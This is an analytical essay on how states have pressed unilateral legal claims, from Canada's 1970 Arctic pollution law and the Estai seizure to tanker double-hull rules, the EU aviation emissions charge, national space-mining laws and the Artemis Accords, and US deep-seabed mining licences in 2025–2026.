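States can accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance but exclude certain subjects. On 7 April 1970, the day before it introduced the bill, Canada excluded disputes about marine pollution near its coast. Trudeau explained that the law had not kept up with new realities and that Canada would help it develop. Canada widened its territorial sea to twelve miles at the same time but left that measure open to challenge in the Court. *Canada Moves to Stop Arctic Pollution*, a newspaper report from that April, says that Washington seemed as upset about the exclusion as about the pollution rules.

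On 15 April the United States protested that international law gave Canada no basis for regulating the high seas, and said it would neither accept nor acquiesce in the claim. It worried mainly about the precedent, because if Canada could regulate pollution 100 miles out, other countries could regulate for other purposes, some of them unreasonable. Canada replied that a coastal state had a right of self-defence against threats to its environment, and that American nuclear tests had closed large areas of ocean to everyone else. Other maritime states objected too, and a Canadian lawyer quoted by Solski recalled "a drawer full of protests".

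Canada relied on an existing right while its prime minister nearly admitted that the law would have to change. By keeping the matter out of court, it avoided a judgment that might have ended the claim before other states could accept it. *Arctic Anti-Pollution* suggested that Canada could have negotiated special agreements, as the United States had done with several coastal states before its nuclear-powered ship *Savannah* entered their waters. But those agreements covered one ship, and Canada wanted rules for all tankers that might come.

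### The bargain behind Article 234

Canada then looked for international approval. At the UN environment conference in Stockholm in 1972, it proposed that coastal states should have "special authority" over pollution beyond their territorial waters, but the conference did not endorse the idea. In 1973 the UN shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), held a conference on pollution from ships. Delegates considered a clause that barred states from setting their own design rules for foreign ships, except in waters with an exceptionally vulnerable environment. The exception suited Canada, and a committee approved the clause by 29 votes to 10. Before the final vote, the Soviet delegation received new instructions from Moscow and withdrew its support, as did several allies. The clause failed because the vote, 26 to 22 in favor, fell short of the required two-thirds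 majority.

At the third UN conference on the law of the sea, Canada at first asked for special powers in all kinds of hazardous waters, including shallow and congested channels. The maritime states refused. In August 1974 Canada told American diplomats that it could accept a rule for icy waters only, and the two countries negotiated for two days the following January. Declassified American cables that Solski examined show the outline of a deal in which Canada would get its special rules in ice-covered waters and would support the naval powers on free transit through international straits. But the Americans wanted the IMO to have binding authority over Canada's standards, and Canada would accept only its advice.

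Soviet diplomats settled the question of international review. The Soviet Union had an Arctic sea route along Siberia, and in April 1975 it told Canada and the United States that it would never submit its navigation rules to the IMO. In February 1976 it joined Canada in proposing a text that did not require international review. This surprised the Americans, who feared that Canada might obtain its Arctic article without supporting them on straits. By mid-April the three delegations had agreed on a text, which changed little before it became Article 234 of the 1982 convention.

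Article 234 of UNCLOS lets a coastal state adopt and enforce its own laws against pollution from ships in ice-covered areas within 200 miles of its coast. Ice must be present for most of the year and make navigation hazardous, and pollution must threaten major or irreversible harm. The laws may not discriminate and must have "due regard to navigation". Hossain's *Article 234 of UNCLOS and the Arctic Prerogative for an Ice-covered Area* describes this as an exception to the usual rules for the 200-mile zone. Outside ice-covered areas, a coastal state generally needs the IMO's approval to set stricter pollution rules for foreign ships in the zone than the international ones. Canada had claimed 100 miles in 1970, and the convention gave it 200.

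American officials acknowledged in a secret memorandum of April 1976 that the text gave coastal states "complete powers with regard to vessel pollution control" in these areas. In return, the United States obtained Canada's support on straits and an exemption for warships. It also limited the precedent to a region that few merchant ships used. The three governments agreed to keep the article from most other delegations until late in the conference, so that countries with other kinds of vulnerable coasts would not ask for the same powers.

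Article 234 was therefore largely the work of three specially affected states. The other delegations accepted it without dissent, which makes Canada's claim the most successful of the claims to prevent harm. But the powers they accepted applied to icy seas with little traffic, and they did not endorse the broader principle that Canada had proposed in Stockholm.

### Arguments over the Arctic rules today

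The negotiators did not settle whether the Northwest Passage is internal waters, as Canada holds, or an international strait, as the United States holds. They also left "due regard to navigation" undefined. In its memorandum, the United States had asked for an understanding that Arctic rules would not impede navigation in practice, but Solski found no sign that Canada or the Soviet Union ever agreed to one.

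Canada extended its act to 200 miles in 2009. The next year it required larger ships to report to its authorities and get clearance before entering its Arctic waters, and it told the IMO that Article 234 was "a complete legal justification". The United States objected in August 2010, arguing that a state may not make passage depend on its permission and that Canada should have taken the scheme to the IMO. Russia introduced a permit system for its Northern Sea Route in 2013, and used it that year to refuse entry to the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise*. In 2015 the United States protested that system too, partly because it did not expressly exempt warships.

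In these notes, the United States disputes how far the powers extend but does not repeat its 1970 argument that a coastal state has no such powers. The retreat of Arctic ice may be a more serious threat to the Canadian and Russian rules, because Article 234 applies only where ice covers the sea for most of the year.

### Canada seizes the *Estai*

Canada went further in a dispute over turbot, a flatfish also known as Greenland halibut. Parts of the Grand Banks, the fishing grounds off Newfoundland, lie just outside Canada's 200-mile zone, so foreign fleets could fish there for stocks that Canada was trying to protect nearer the coast. Canada had closed its largest cod fishery in 1992 after the stock collapsed. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which manages fishing beyond the zone, roughly halved the turbot catch for 1995 and gave Canada 60 per cent of it and the European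 Union 12 per cent. The EU used its right to object and set itself a quota of 69 per cent.

In May 1994 Canada amended an act to let its officers seize certain foreign boats on the high seas, and on 3 March 1995 it extended the rules to Spanish and Portuguese boats. Before amending the act, it had again limited the Court's jurisdiction, this time by excluding disputes about conservation measures. Oxman and Kwiatkowska (1999) date this exclusion to 10 May 1994, two days before the amended act became law.

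On 9 March 1995 Canadian patrol vessels intercepted the Spanish trawler *Estai* about 245 miles from the coast and fired warning shots. The boarding party told the master that the trawler was going to St John's in Newfoundland whether or not he cooperated, according to the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments. Spain sent naval vessels to protect its other trawlers and sued Canada. It sought a ruling that the Canadian law was not opposable to it outside the 200-mile zone, according to ASIL's *International Court of Justice Rejects Jurisdiction in Fisheries Jurisdiction Case*. In 1998 the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to five that it lacked jurisdiction because of Canada's exclusion, so it never decided whether the seizure was lawful.

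The two sides had settled the fishing dispute in April 1995. Canada dropped the charges and removed Spain and Portugal from its regulations. European boats received a larger share of the turbot than NAFO had given them, and had to carry observers. Canada gave up the power it had claimed but obtained better enforcement.

In August 1995 a UN conference adopted the Fish Stocks Agreement, which covers fish that migrate over long distances or live on both sides of the 200-mile line. Under the agreement, inspectors from one member of a regional fisheries organisation may board another party's boat on the high seas. If they find clear evidence of a serious violation, they must notify the boat's flag state, which has three working days to respond. If the flag state neither acts nor authorises the inspectors to act, they may take the boat to port. The conference had been meeting since 1993, before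 the seizure of the *Estai*, but the seizure gave the delegates a concrete reason to agree on how boarding should work. Spain later joined the agreement and so accepted a limited form of the high-seas enforcement it had called unlawful in 1995.

### Double hulls

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. It had a single hull, with only one layer of steel between the oil and the sea. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required new tankers using American ports to have double hulls and phased out most single-hulled ones by 2010. Foreign tankers had to comply as well.

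American negotiators had asked for double bottoms on tankers at the 1973 conference and lost. Shipowners and other maritime governments complained about the 1990 act, but they had little legal ground for stopping it. Ports lie within a state's territory, so the state may set conditions for entering them. A proposed clause prohibiting national design rules had also failed at the 1973 conference, where Canada wanted an exception to it.

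In March 1992 the IMO amended the main treaty on pollution from ships to require double hulls or an equally safe design on new tankers everywhere. Shipowners had good reason to want a common rule, because a tanker that could not call at American ports would be worth less. Because the amendments allowed other designs, the United States did not accept them, but most of the world had moved close to its standard within two years. The EU used the same method after the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002. In 2003 it banned single-hulled tankers carrying heavy oil from entering its ports, and that December the IMO agreed to phase out such ships sooner.

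### The EU charges foreign airlines

The EU tried to use its airports in a similar way. In 2002 it warned that it would act on aircraft emissions if the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, did not. Dobson (2020), in *Competing Climate Change Responses*, calls this an "ultimatum strategy". No agreement followed, so in 2008 the EU included aviation in its emissions trading scheme, which caps emissions and requires companies to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. From January 2012 airlines needed allowances for the whole of any flight into or out of the EU, though they received most of these free.

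American airlines challenged the law in a case that reached the EU's Court of Justice. They calculated that only 9 per cent of the emissions from a flight from San Francisco to London occurred in EU airspace, and a quarter over the high seas. The court upheld the law in December 2011, reasoning that the EU has full authority over an aircraft at one of its airports and can require any airline that chooses to land there to follow its rules, even if part of the pollution occurs elsewhere.

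The judgment settled the matter only within the EU. In February 2012 China barred its airlines from taking part in the scheme without government approval, and Airbus complained that China was holding back orders for its aircraft. The US Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply. The objectors thought the charge infringed their sovereignty. *The EU Aviation ETS Caught Between Kyoto and Chicago* attributes this reaction to the EU having adopted the charge without them, and concludes that a good environmental aim was not enough to make it acceptable.

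In November 2012 the European Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights between Europe and the rest of the world, and airlines continued to pay only for flights within Europe. The EU presented this as a temporary concession to help the ICAO talks. In 2016 ICAO adopted a global scheme under which airlines buy credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere. Participation is voluntary until 2027, and total emissions from flying can keep rising as long as airlines buy enough credits. Dobson thinks the EU's threats partly brought about the agreement. If so, the EU gave up a stricter rule for long-haul flights to get it. In 2019 ICAO declared its own scheme the only global one of its kind.

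The EU met less resistance at sea, where it began by requiring only reporting. Foreign governments had far less reason to fight this than a rule that cost their airlines money. In 2015 the EU required ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes to report their emissions on voyages to and from European ports, and in 2016 the IMO adopted a reporting scheme for ships of the same size. The EU publishes figures for individual ships, while the IMO publishes only anonymous totals.

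### Four kinds of pressure

Canada's position on the Arctic coast helped it practically as well as legally. It could point to the coast that a spill would damage, and tankers were unlikely to use the Northwest Passage without Canadian icebreakers. Only states close to the waters they want to regulate can apply this kind of pressure, and it weakens with distance from the shore.

A state that controls entry to its ports can enforce its rules when ships arrive, as Turkey could with the *Lotus*, without having to patrol the ocean. This method worked better for tankers than for aircraft because an inspector can check a hull in port, whereas the EU was charging for aircraft emissions over other countries and the open ocean. The airlines' governments were also willing to retaliate.

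A government can also refuse to let foreign goods into its market, and the EU later used access to its market in its rules on AI. The United States banned imports of tuna from fleets that killed too many dolphins, and of shrimp from countries whose trawlers did not protect sea turtles. Treaties with Latin American countries followed on turtles in 1996 and on dolphins in 1998, as *Transnationalism, Unilateralism and International Law* (2011) recounts. In the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia, the turtle talks led only to a non-binding memorandum. Restricting market access works best for states with large markets, and less well against countries that can threaten to close an equally valuable market in return.

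Force gave Canada a quick result in 1995, but it was the riskiest method. After seizing one trawler, it could hardly have kept seizing boats that the Spanish navy was protecting when Canada needed the EU's agreement on quotas.

### Should one state make rules for others?

The American international lawyer Daniel Bodansky defended some unilateral environmental measures in 2000. He accepted that international action is preferable but argued that it is often impossible, so states may have to choose between acting alone and doing nothing. A state that acts alone can also prompt others to build a common system. He distinguished measures that impose a purely national policy from those that promote an international norm, and thought each measure should be judged by whether it helps achieve a desirable result.

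*Arctic Anti-Pollution* had already set out the main objection in 1971. If Canada could dictate how foreigners built their tankers, any country that controlled an important sea passage could set tanker design for the whole world. The comment compared this to a 1959 American case in which the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring lorries from other states to have a special mudguard, because the rule placed too great a burden on trade between the states. International shipping has no such court, so shipowners could face national rules that contradict each other. In 1990 the United States did much of what the comment had warned against, using control of its ports rather than of a sea passage.

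Poorer countries also complain about who pays. In *EU Climate Change Unilateralism*, Scott and Rajamani (2012) supported the EU's aims and did not object to its acting alone. But they argued that the EU had given too little weight to the principle that a country's responsibility for climate change depends on its contribution to the problem and its means. The EU had offered to waive its charge for flights from countries with adequate climate measures, but this offer was still unequal because the EU would decide what was adequate.

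Bodansky's defence is persuasive where negotiations have stalled and the harm is serious, as with oil tankers. It is less persuasive as a general permission to act alone, because a government that does so also judges whether its own action is justified. In *Transnationalism, Unilateralism and International Law*, he and Gregory Shaffer accepted that international law should guard against self-serving measures, but without preventing one country's rules from influencing others.

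World Trade Organization judges applied a similar test to the American shrimp ban, the subject of what the trade lawyer Robert Howse called the most divisive debate in trade and environment policy. In 1998 they accepted protecting turtles as a legitimate aim but ruled against the United States for two reasons. It had negotiated seriously with Latin American countries but not with the Asian countries that had brought the case, and it had insisted on essentially the same methods everywhere. The United States then made the rules more flexible and opened talks with the Asian countries, and in 2001 the judges let it keep the ban while it continued to negotiate in good faith.

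## Rights to space resources, 2015 to 2026

The states that have passed laws on space mining since 2015 argue that international law does not have to change, whereas Canada's prime minister came close to admitting in 1970 that his Arctic claim went beyond existing law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from appropriating the Moon or any other part of outer space, but it does not settle who owns ice or metal that someone has dug out. The states with mining laws hold that the miner can own it, and they are trying to get this interpretation accepted through national laws and a shared declaration, without amending the treaty.

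### The American statute of 2015

President Obama signed the US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act on 25 November 2015. One part of it, the Space Resource Exploration and Utilization Act, covers non-living material in outer space, including water and minerals. A US citizen or company that recovers such material commercially is entitled to possess, own, transport, use and sell it. The right begins only once the material has been obtained, so a company cannot register a crater or an asteroid and keep rivals away from it.

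Congress stated in the space act that the United States was not asserting sovereignty, exclusive rights or jurisdiction over any celestial body, or ownership of one. It had done the same for the seabed in its mining law of 1980. A seabed licence reserves a site against other Americans, but the space act reserves no sites and only tells the president to promote the right of Americans to work free from harmful interference.

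The grant also applies only if it is consistent with the international obligations of the United States. If the Outer Space Treaty forbids anyone to own extracted material, the statute arguably gives American miners no rights. Congress could not settle that question by itself, and a company that wants to sell lunar metal abroad needs foreign courts to accept its title. In *Space Resources Exploitation from the International and Domestic Law Perspectives*, a Russian critique, Volynskaya (2016) raised serious doubts about whether the act complied with Article II, the treaty's ban on national appropriation.

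### Luxembourg, the Emirates and Japan

In July 2017, Luxembourg, which has a large satellite industry, became the second country to legislate. Its law opens with the statement that space resources can be owned. The United Arab Emirates and Japan followed in 2019 and 2021.

| State | Who can benefit | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | US citizens and companies | They own what they obtain |
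| Luxembourg, 2017 | Companies based in Luxembourg, whatever their owners' nationality | Space resources can be owned; each mission needs government approval |
| United Arab Emirates, 2019 | Holders of a government permit | The cabinet sets the conditions for acquiring and trading resources |
| Japan, 2021 | Holders of a licence with an approved plan | They own what they extract under the plan once they take possession of it |

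Luxembourg wanted to attract foreign investors, so it did not require companies to be locally owned. Japan requires its government to publish the place, period and method of each approved activity. This gives other states notice, so their later silence can count as evidence of acceptance. The United Arab Emirates left most of the detail to secondary rules, which its cabinet issued in 2023. It also replaced its 2019 law with a new one that year.

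In *International Legal and National Aspects of Regulation of Space Resource Extraction Activities*, the Russian academics Pavlova and Klyuchnikova found that these four laws do not formally challenge the ban on appropriation but create ownership in practice. This description is fair, but whether it is a criticism depends on what the ban covers.

### Does owning the ice mean owning the place?

Supporters of space mining often compare it to fishing, where a crew owns its catch but not the sea. By this reasoning, a company could own a tonne of lunar ice without having any right to the crater. Haqq-Misra (2023) similarly argues in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that Article II does not necessarily prevent asteroid mining, so long as the miner's use of resources remains distinct from a claim to territory. Article I supports this reading, because it makes outer space free to use, and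 using a resource such as water often means consuming it.

The comparison is weaker for minerals than for fish. Fish move and breed, so a crew that takes a reasonable catch leaves the fishing ground much as it found it. Ice and metal are part of the ground, so mining them removes a piece of the celestial body, and a miner may have to stay in one spot for years. Article II specifically rules out appropriation "by means of use or occupation". Biggs made a similar objection to seabed mining in 1975.

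Asteroids raise a harder problem. In 2023, NASA, the US space agency, gave the company TransAstra a contract for an inflatable device that could envelop an object in space. *Resource extraction in outer space* relates this to the right of capture, under which a resource belongs to whoever first takes control of it. But a company that bagged a small asteroid would hold the entire celestial body, so there would be no distinction between the resource and the place. The paper also suggests a parallel with the US General Mining Law of 1872, which lets prospectors stake claims on public land. That parallel is less helpful to miners, because the US government owned the land it opened to them, and Article II bars every government from owning territory in space.

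The weakest argument is that Article II bans only "national" appropriation, so private companies might be free to take what they like. It is weak because a company's property rights depend on a state that recognises them, and the treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 gives the supporters a stronger argument. It bars ownership of natural resources "in place", which suggests that someone may own them once they are removed. Space Renaissance International, which campaigns for space settlement, relies on these words in its *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). But the agreement's parties also promised to set up an international regime for mining, so they did not plan to leave the matter to national licences.

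On balance, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty is compatible with owning modest amounts of extracted material. It is harder to reconcile with mining that uses up a deposit or keeps others out of an area for decades. The text does not specify where the limit lies, so what states have done since 1967 matters in interpreting it.

### Later practice as a guide to the treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the standard rules for interpreting treaties. Article 31(3)(b) requires an interpreter to take into account later practice in applying the treaty, if that practice "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". Courts treat this rule as customary law, so it also applies to older treaties and to states that never joined the Vienna Convention, such as the United States.

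This rule of treaty interpretation suits governments that want to mine in space. A state that claims a new customary right has to act before the law allows it, whereas a state that interprets a treaty can say its conduct was always lawful. The interpretation needs agreement among the treaty's parties, but that agreement need not be legally binding. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that the number of parties that must actively take part can vary, and that the others can accept by staying silent when the circumstances call for a reaction.

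But the standard is stricter in one respect than the standard for custom, which can form even if a few states object. Under article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention, the practice has to show that the parties as a whole agree, so an open and continuing objection by even one important party is a serious obstacle. Practice that only some parties accept can still support an interpretation under article 32, but it carries less weight.

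### The Artemis Accords

In April 2020 President Trump ordered American officials to seek international support for the recovery and use of space resources, and to object to any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary law. That October the United States and seven other countries, including Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan, signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for civil space exploration.

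In section 10 of the Accords, the signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" under Article II. The word "inherently" leaves open the possibility that some extraction does, such as taking an entire asteroid. The section does not mention ownership and provides only that contracts and other legal instruments on space resources should be consistent with the treaty. A government that signs therefore accepts less than the American statute grants. The signatories also agree to inform the UN Secretary-General about their extraction and to contribute to international rules on it.

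Section 11 of the Artemis Accords introduces safety zones. A state marks out the area in which its operations, or an accident, could reasonably cause harmful interference, and the states concerned notify each other and coordinate within it. The zone's size should depend on the activity and follow accepted engineering principles. The zone ends when the operation does. The signatories base this on the Outer Space Treaty, which already requires states to have due regard for each other's activities and to consult if they expect to cause harmful interference.

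A safety zone does not formally exclude anyone, because the signatories also promise to respect free access to all parts of celestial bodies. In practice, it could exclude others where a resource is scarce. Scientists think that ice lies in permanently shadowed areas near the Moon's south pole, and the first state to operate in a small crater could surround the useful part of it with a zone. Another state would then have to negotiate or risk blame for an accident. Ships on Earth must keep out of safety zones of up to 500 metres around offshore platforms, but there the coastal state has jurisdiction over the platform and rights to the seabed, and no state has comparable rights on the Moon.

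By September 2026 the signatories had also agreed on recommendations for avoiding interference with one another's missions. These may make the zones more predictable among signatories, but Russian and Chinese missions would have no duty to follow the recommendations.

### Who has signed

The Accords have spread well beyond traditional US allies. Djibouti became the 72nd signatory, and the eighth from Africa, on 14 September 2026 (NASA, 2026). By 28 September there were 76. *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories* (Dooren, 2026) puts that at nearly two-thirds of the countries that have signed the Outer Space Treaty. Uzbekistan joined in October, and NASA announced Vietnam as the 78th later that month.

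Tech Times' *Artemis Accords Update* (2026) lists 65 signatories as of May, including India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. It also lists Colombia and Ecuador, which claimed parts of the geostationary orbit in 1976.

At least eleven of the seventeen parties to the Moon Agreement have also signed the Artemis Accords: Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands, Peru, the Philippines and Uruguay. They include all five states whose ratifications brought the Moon Agreement into force. Saudi Arabia signed the Accords in 2022 and then withdrew from the Moon Agreement, but the eleven have stayed in both. They can argue that the Accords concern extracted material and the Moon Agreement concerns resources still in place. This argument works for now, but it will become harder to maintain if companies start mining before the international regime promised in the Moon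 Agreement exists.

Signing the Accords is also only limited evidence of a government's views on mining. Countries join partly to work with NASA, and some signatories still emphasise the restrictions. Mexico stressed shared benefit and non-appropriation at a 2025 meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session*. Another United Nations transcript from that session records the Dominican Republic insisting that states uphold non-appropriation. Both positions are compatible with the Accords, but neither amounts to support for ownership under national law.

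### Russia and China

Russia has not signed, but it does not completely reject mining. In a submission to the UN, published by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, it accepted that the 1967 treaty does not restrict the use of natural resources, including their extraction. But it argued that such use cannot amount to "national appropriation" that generates a right of ownership. It left open how Article II should apply in detail.

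Russia and the Accords' signatories therefore agree that a state may extract resources but disagree about what the miner acquires. Russia's position is difficult to apply to a mission that turns lunar ice into fuel, because burning the fuel uses up the ice as completely as any owner could. The position makes more sense for sales, because a seller must have ownership to transfer.

Russia also objects to how the other side is making the rules. *Science Council for International Space Law*, a statement from Russia's Diplomatic Academy, complains that leading space powers "steered by the US" reject any new universal treaty. It predicts that they will draft non-binding rules to suit themselves and then put them into effect through national laws and agreements with like-minded countries. This account of the strategy is largely accurate, except that most of those countries are also negotiating at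 the UN.

China has not signed the Accords either, and like Russia, it has no law specifically governing ownership of space resources. It is planning a lunar research station with Russia and has submitted its own proposals to the UN talks. China brought lunar samples to Earth in 2020 and 2024 and has lent some of the 2020 samples to foreign laboratories, so it evidently considers itself their owner. This is little evidence of whether it would accept a private company's title to material mined for sale.

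Opposition extends beyond these two countries. The National Space Society's *COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025), published by the American advocacy group, records that some members of the UN's space committee argued at its 2025 session that national laws on commercial extraction were incompatible with Article II. Others defended the laws as consistent with the treaty. This disagreement shows that the parties have not yet reached the agreement that article 31(3)(b) requires.

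### The UN draft principles

The UN committee created a working group on space resources in 2021. According to UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the group has to study the existing law and draft initial principles by 2027. The whole committee would have to approve them by consensus, and the General Assembly might then adopt them as a resolution.

In July 2025, the group's chair and vice-chair, Steven Freeland and Ayman Ahmed, circulated a revised text, *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*. It separated the points on which there seemed to be a common understanding from those on which there was none. The first part would let states conduct resource activities if they preserve access for others and do not appropriate territory. States would have to report the nature and location of their work and consult any state that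 feared harmful interference.

The second part contains the main ideas of the Artemis Accords. One clause repeats almost word for word the Accords' statement that extraction does not inherently constitute national appropriation. Another would let states establish temporary safety zones, but delegations had not agreed whether a state must notify everyone first. A duty to avoid depleting an area's resources or destroying a celestial body was also unsettled. Freeland and Ahmed included one member's proposal to consider a special international body to check compliance, and a list of possible later subjects such as benefit sharing and the transfer of ownership rights.

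According to Space Renaissance International, negotiators moved towards the American reading in September 2025 by provisionally adding similar language on extraction to the principle on non-appropriation. But the October draft still listed the separate clause among the points on which negotiators had no common understanding.

In April 2026 Freeland told delegates that a consolidated draft would reach governments by early September. The group planned up to six more meetings from 24 September and aimed for consensus by 2027, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. The principles therefore remain a draft in late 2026.

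A consensus text with the extraction clause would help the claim more than another twenty signatures on the Artemis Accords. The text would not be binding, but Russia and China would have accepted the interpretation, and their objections are the main weakness in the existing state practice. Because their agreement matters, they can ask for something in return, and so can developing countries that want a share of the benefits.

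### What no state has done yet

States have long treated material from space as property when they collected it for science. The United States gave pieces of Apollo Moon rock as gifts. In 1993 Sotheby's sold three specks of lunar soil from a Soviet probe for $442,500, and no government is known to have protested. This is evidence that owning extracted material does not always breach Article II. But the quantities were tiny, and the Moon Agreement deals with scientific samples separately from mining, so governments could accept ownership of samples without accepting ownership of mined resources.

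In 2020, NASA tried to create a commercial precedent by agreeing to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies. The companies were to collect the soil, photograph it and transfer ownership to NASA on the Moon. The Japanese company ispace, which held two of the contracts through its offices in Japan and Luxembourg, crashed landers in 2023 and 2025. A rover belonging to Lunar Outpost, which had bid one dollar, reached the Moon in March 2025 but could not leave its lander, which had tipped over.

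The next stage of the American programme is partly a search for resources to mine. In November 2026 NASA announced plans for PROMISE, a nuclear-powered rover that will assess the resources at the Moon's south pole. No state is known to have declared a safety zone there, or to have licensed a company that then mined resources in space and sold them.

The claim has therefore gained far more support in declarations than in conduct. Four states have laws that provide for private rights to space resources, while 78 have endorsed the more cautious statement that extraction is not inherently appropriation. Russia rejects the view that extraction confers ownership, and UN negotiators have not resolved the disagreement. Most governments have had little reason to object strongly, because no miner has yet taken resources that they wanted for themselves.

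## Deep-seabed mining under US licence, 2025 to 2026

Unlike space, the deep seabed has an international body that licenses mining, the International Seabed Authority, which has existed since 1994. Its members are 171 countries and the European Union. The United States is not a member, and in 2025 it revived the licensing system it had created in 1980 for companies that want to mine without the Authority's permission. Most governments refused to recognise such licences in the 1980s, so the new applications test whether a claim they once rejected can succeed against a treaty body that is already operating.

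### The 2025 order and the 2026 rule

On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, which told his commerce secretary to speed up licences and permits for mining the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. He argued that the country needed critical minerals from sources that no foreign adversary controlled. The order does not mention international law or the International Seabed Authority, according to *The United States to Issue Licenses and Permits for Commercial Seabed Mining* (2025), a note in the American Journal of International Law. The House Committee on Natural Resources (2026) later warned that China held more exploration licences from the Authority than any other country.

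The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handles US applications. Its rules from the 1980s required a company to hold an exploration licence before applying for a commercial recovery permit, which allows mining. NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), a final rule of 21 January, lets a company apply for both at once.

NOAA reasoned that surveys and underwater vehicles have improved so much that some companies already know their sites well. Critics replied that exploration is supposed to supply the environmental data for a later decision on mining. Of the 1,736 individual written comments that NOAA received, 1,477 opposed the rule or deep-seabed mining in general. NOAA called the change procedural and said it would still prepare an environmental impact statement before issuing any licence or permit.

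### The Metals Company's application

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, was the first to use the new procedure. It wants to collect manganese nodules from the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific. In KIOS's *Countries are negotiating rules to mine the deep sea* (2026), the company's environmental manager compared the collecting machine to a large vacuum cleaner.

The company began in the Authority's system, where its subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold exploration contracts. But the Authority has not finished its mining regulations. It missed its own 2020 target, a 2023 deadline that Nauru triggered under the convention, and another target in 2025. In late 2024 Nauru announced that the company's subsidiary would apply anyway, under a clause that allows provisional approval before the regulations exist. No company has yet submitted such an application. Gerard Barron, the chief executive,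 accused member states of "failing to deliver the regulatory clarity they committed to years ago". Days after Trump's order, the company's new American subsidiary applied to NOAA instead.

The first request for a recovery permit covered about 25,000 square kilometres. The day after NOAA published its rule, the company applied for a combined licence and permit covering about 65,000 square kilometres. It estimates that this area holds 619 million tonnes of nodules (The Metals Company, *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance*, 2026). Parts of the area are also covered by contracts that the Nauru and Tonga subsidiaries hold with the Authority (The Legal 500, *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order*, 2026). The same corporate group therefore has the Authority's permission to explore some of the seabed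 that it is asking the United States for permission to mine.

NOAA found the application complete in April 2026 and published it in August. The next step is certification, NOAA's finding that the company has the money and technology for the project and that its plan meets the 1980 act's requirements. NOAA expected to decide on certification by the end of October. After receiving more than 1,600 public comments, it moved the date to mid-December, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026).

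NOAA will decide on The Metals Company's seabed mining permit some time after December 2026, because it must first publish a draft environmental impact statement, take comments and finish the statement. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) gives the mistaken impression that the December decision is about the permit itself. In May the company expected the permit by the end of March 2027, but it now expects it some time before it puts its mining equipment into service in the last quarter of that year. At an industry conference in Japan, Erik Noble, a senior NOAA official, promised a first permit within twelve months, according to Van Dyke's pro-mining blog post *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

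The company has also applied to explore a separate area of about 122,000 square kilometres. NOAA certified that application in May, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026), whose headline wrongly says that NOAA approved a licence. Two conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September, alleging that NOAA released none of the relevant documents for public review, according to Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The case does not concern the 65,000 square kilometres, and it rests on American rules about public participation, so the groups could win without the court deciding whether international law allows the mining.

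The Trump administration is also leasing seabed closer to land. In November 2026 it auctioned exploration areas off American Samoa, the first sale of its kind in US waters, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026). Many American Samoan leaders have raised concerns. But the law of the continental shelf already gives the United States the rights to those minerals, so the sale does not depend on other states accepting a new claim.

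### How much seabed the applicants want

Other companies have followed. At least seven had filed about a dozen applications since April 2025, and nine applications were still active, when Alberts and Alegría, in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, analysed them for the environmental news site Mongabay. UA.News' *US Pacific seabed claims could reach 963,000 sq km* gives Mongabay's exact figures for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone:

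| Area | Square kilometres |
|---|---|
| Seven applications to NOAA from six companies | 727,738 |
| Lockheed Martin's two American licences from 1984 | 234,896 |
| American total | 962,634 |
| The Authority's 17 exploration contracts | 1.23 million |

The American total equals nearly 80 per cent of the area under contract with the Authority and about half of all the area the Authority has designated for mining in the zone, including areas held in reserve partly to benefit developing countries. Mongabay left out another 147,430 square kilometres because the coordinates were not public.

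These figures are what companies have requested, and NOAA may approve less. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in April that neither the United States nor any international organisation had authorised mining beyond national jurisdiction.

The locations of the areas sought may cause more trouble than their size. Some American applications overlap with one another, and some overlap with the Authority's contract areas or reserves. NOAA can decide which American applicant has priority, but neither NOAA nor the Authority can settle a conflict between their two systems in a way the other accepts. In the 1980s the Soviet Union and the Western governments had to resolve such overlaps by negotiation.

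### What the United States claims

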